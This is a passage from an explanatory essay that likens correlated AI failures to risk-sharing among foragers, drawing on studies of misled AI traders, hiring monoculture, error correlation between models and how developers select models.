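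AI systems that do different jobs can still suffer the same shock. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which every AI trader read commentary claiming that a share's estimated value was 25–30% too high. When AI models did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times the baseline. Each run used only one family of models, but the commentary misled all three families tested, so mixing them might not have helped much. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes another common shock, in which one of the few cloud companies or model providers that many services depend on fails. Like a regional drought, such an outage could stop very different systems at once.

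### Who bears the loss

When an AI system fails, the loss falls on the person who relied on it, the company that deployed it or someone else its decision affected, whereas a forager who finds no food may go hungry. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, but any whom the models wrongly rejected bore the loss.

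A developer could compensate customers for failures, and companies that use AI could insure one another. These transfers would smooth the incomes of people and companies, so they would be the members of the pool. Under the *k* rule, a company that bears only part of a loss has reason to take more risk, but this is an effect of the insurance and doesn't require any AI system to have an attitude to risk.

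Passing a failed job to another system is closer to food sharing. Chen found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of six models with similar accuracy. If each model fails on a fifth of jobs, a second model can do 46% of the jobs that the first gets wrong, compared with 80% if their failures were independent. Asking the same model again would fix only 16%, since Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated attempts.

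One AI system can make up for another's failure only if someone notices the failure. Everyone in camp can see that a hunter has come home with nothing, but a system's wrong answer can look as good as a right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority answer was right for only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so users would have done better to rely on it alone than on the majority answer.

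Chen also tested four programs that tried to choose the right model for each question. The most successful achieved about 9% of the possible improvement over always using the best model, a result too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A pool of AI systems can therefore include one that has the right answer and still fail to give that answer to the user.

Even when the handover works, the benefit goes to the user. For the system that failed, the handover is closer to competition than to insurance. A camp feeds an unlucky hunter so that he can hunt again, but a company that keeps passing a model's jobs to a rival may soon stop paying for that model.

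### What developers select

Developers keep some models, abandon others and build new ones from those they keep. This resembles selection on a lineage, but models from rival developers mostly belong to different lineages. Differences between separate lineages don't give any of them the benefit of spreading risk, as with Heller and Nehama's bold and cautious families. To get that benefit, a single lineage would have to include systems that fail at different times.

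A single developer could try to build such a range, but its versions may be too similar. In Hossain and colleagues' test, three Gemini models together provided only as much information as 1.6 independent judges. The lineage might spread its risk better by doing unrelated kinds of work, as long as no single fault or outage affected all of them.

The boundaries between lineages are also unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may write alike because they learn from shared data or from text that other models produced. A new model could therefore acquire a weakness from a rival company's model as well as from its own predecessor.

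Extinction is also less final for software, because a developer that withdraws a model can keep its files and restore it later. The developer can also make thousands of copies of a successful model at once, rather than over generations.

The traits that selection favours would depend on how developers choose between models. A developer that keeps whichever model has the highest average test score does not penalise it for failing on the same questions as other models. Selection would penalise shared failure if developers could fund new models only from what their existing ones earned, because a bad year for all of a developer's models would leave it with less to spend on every later generation.
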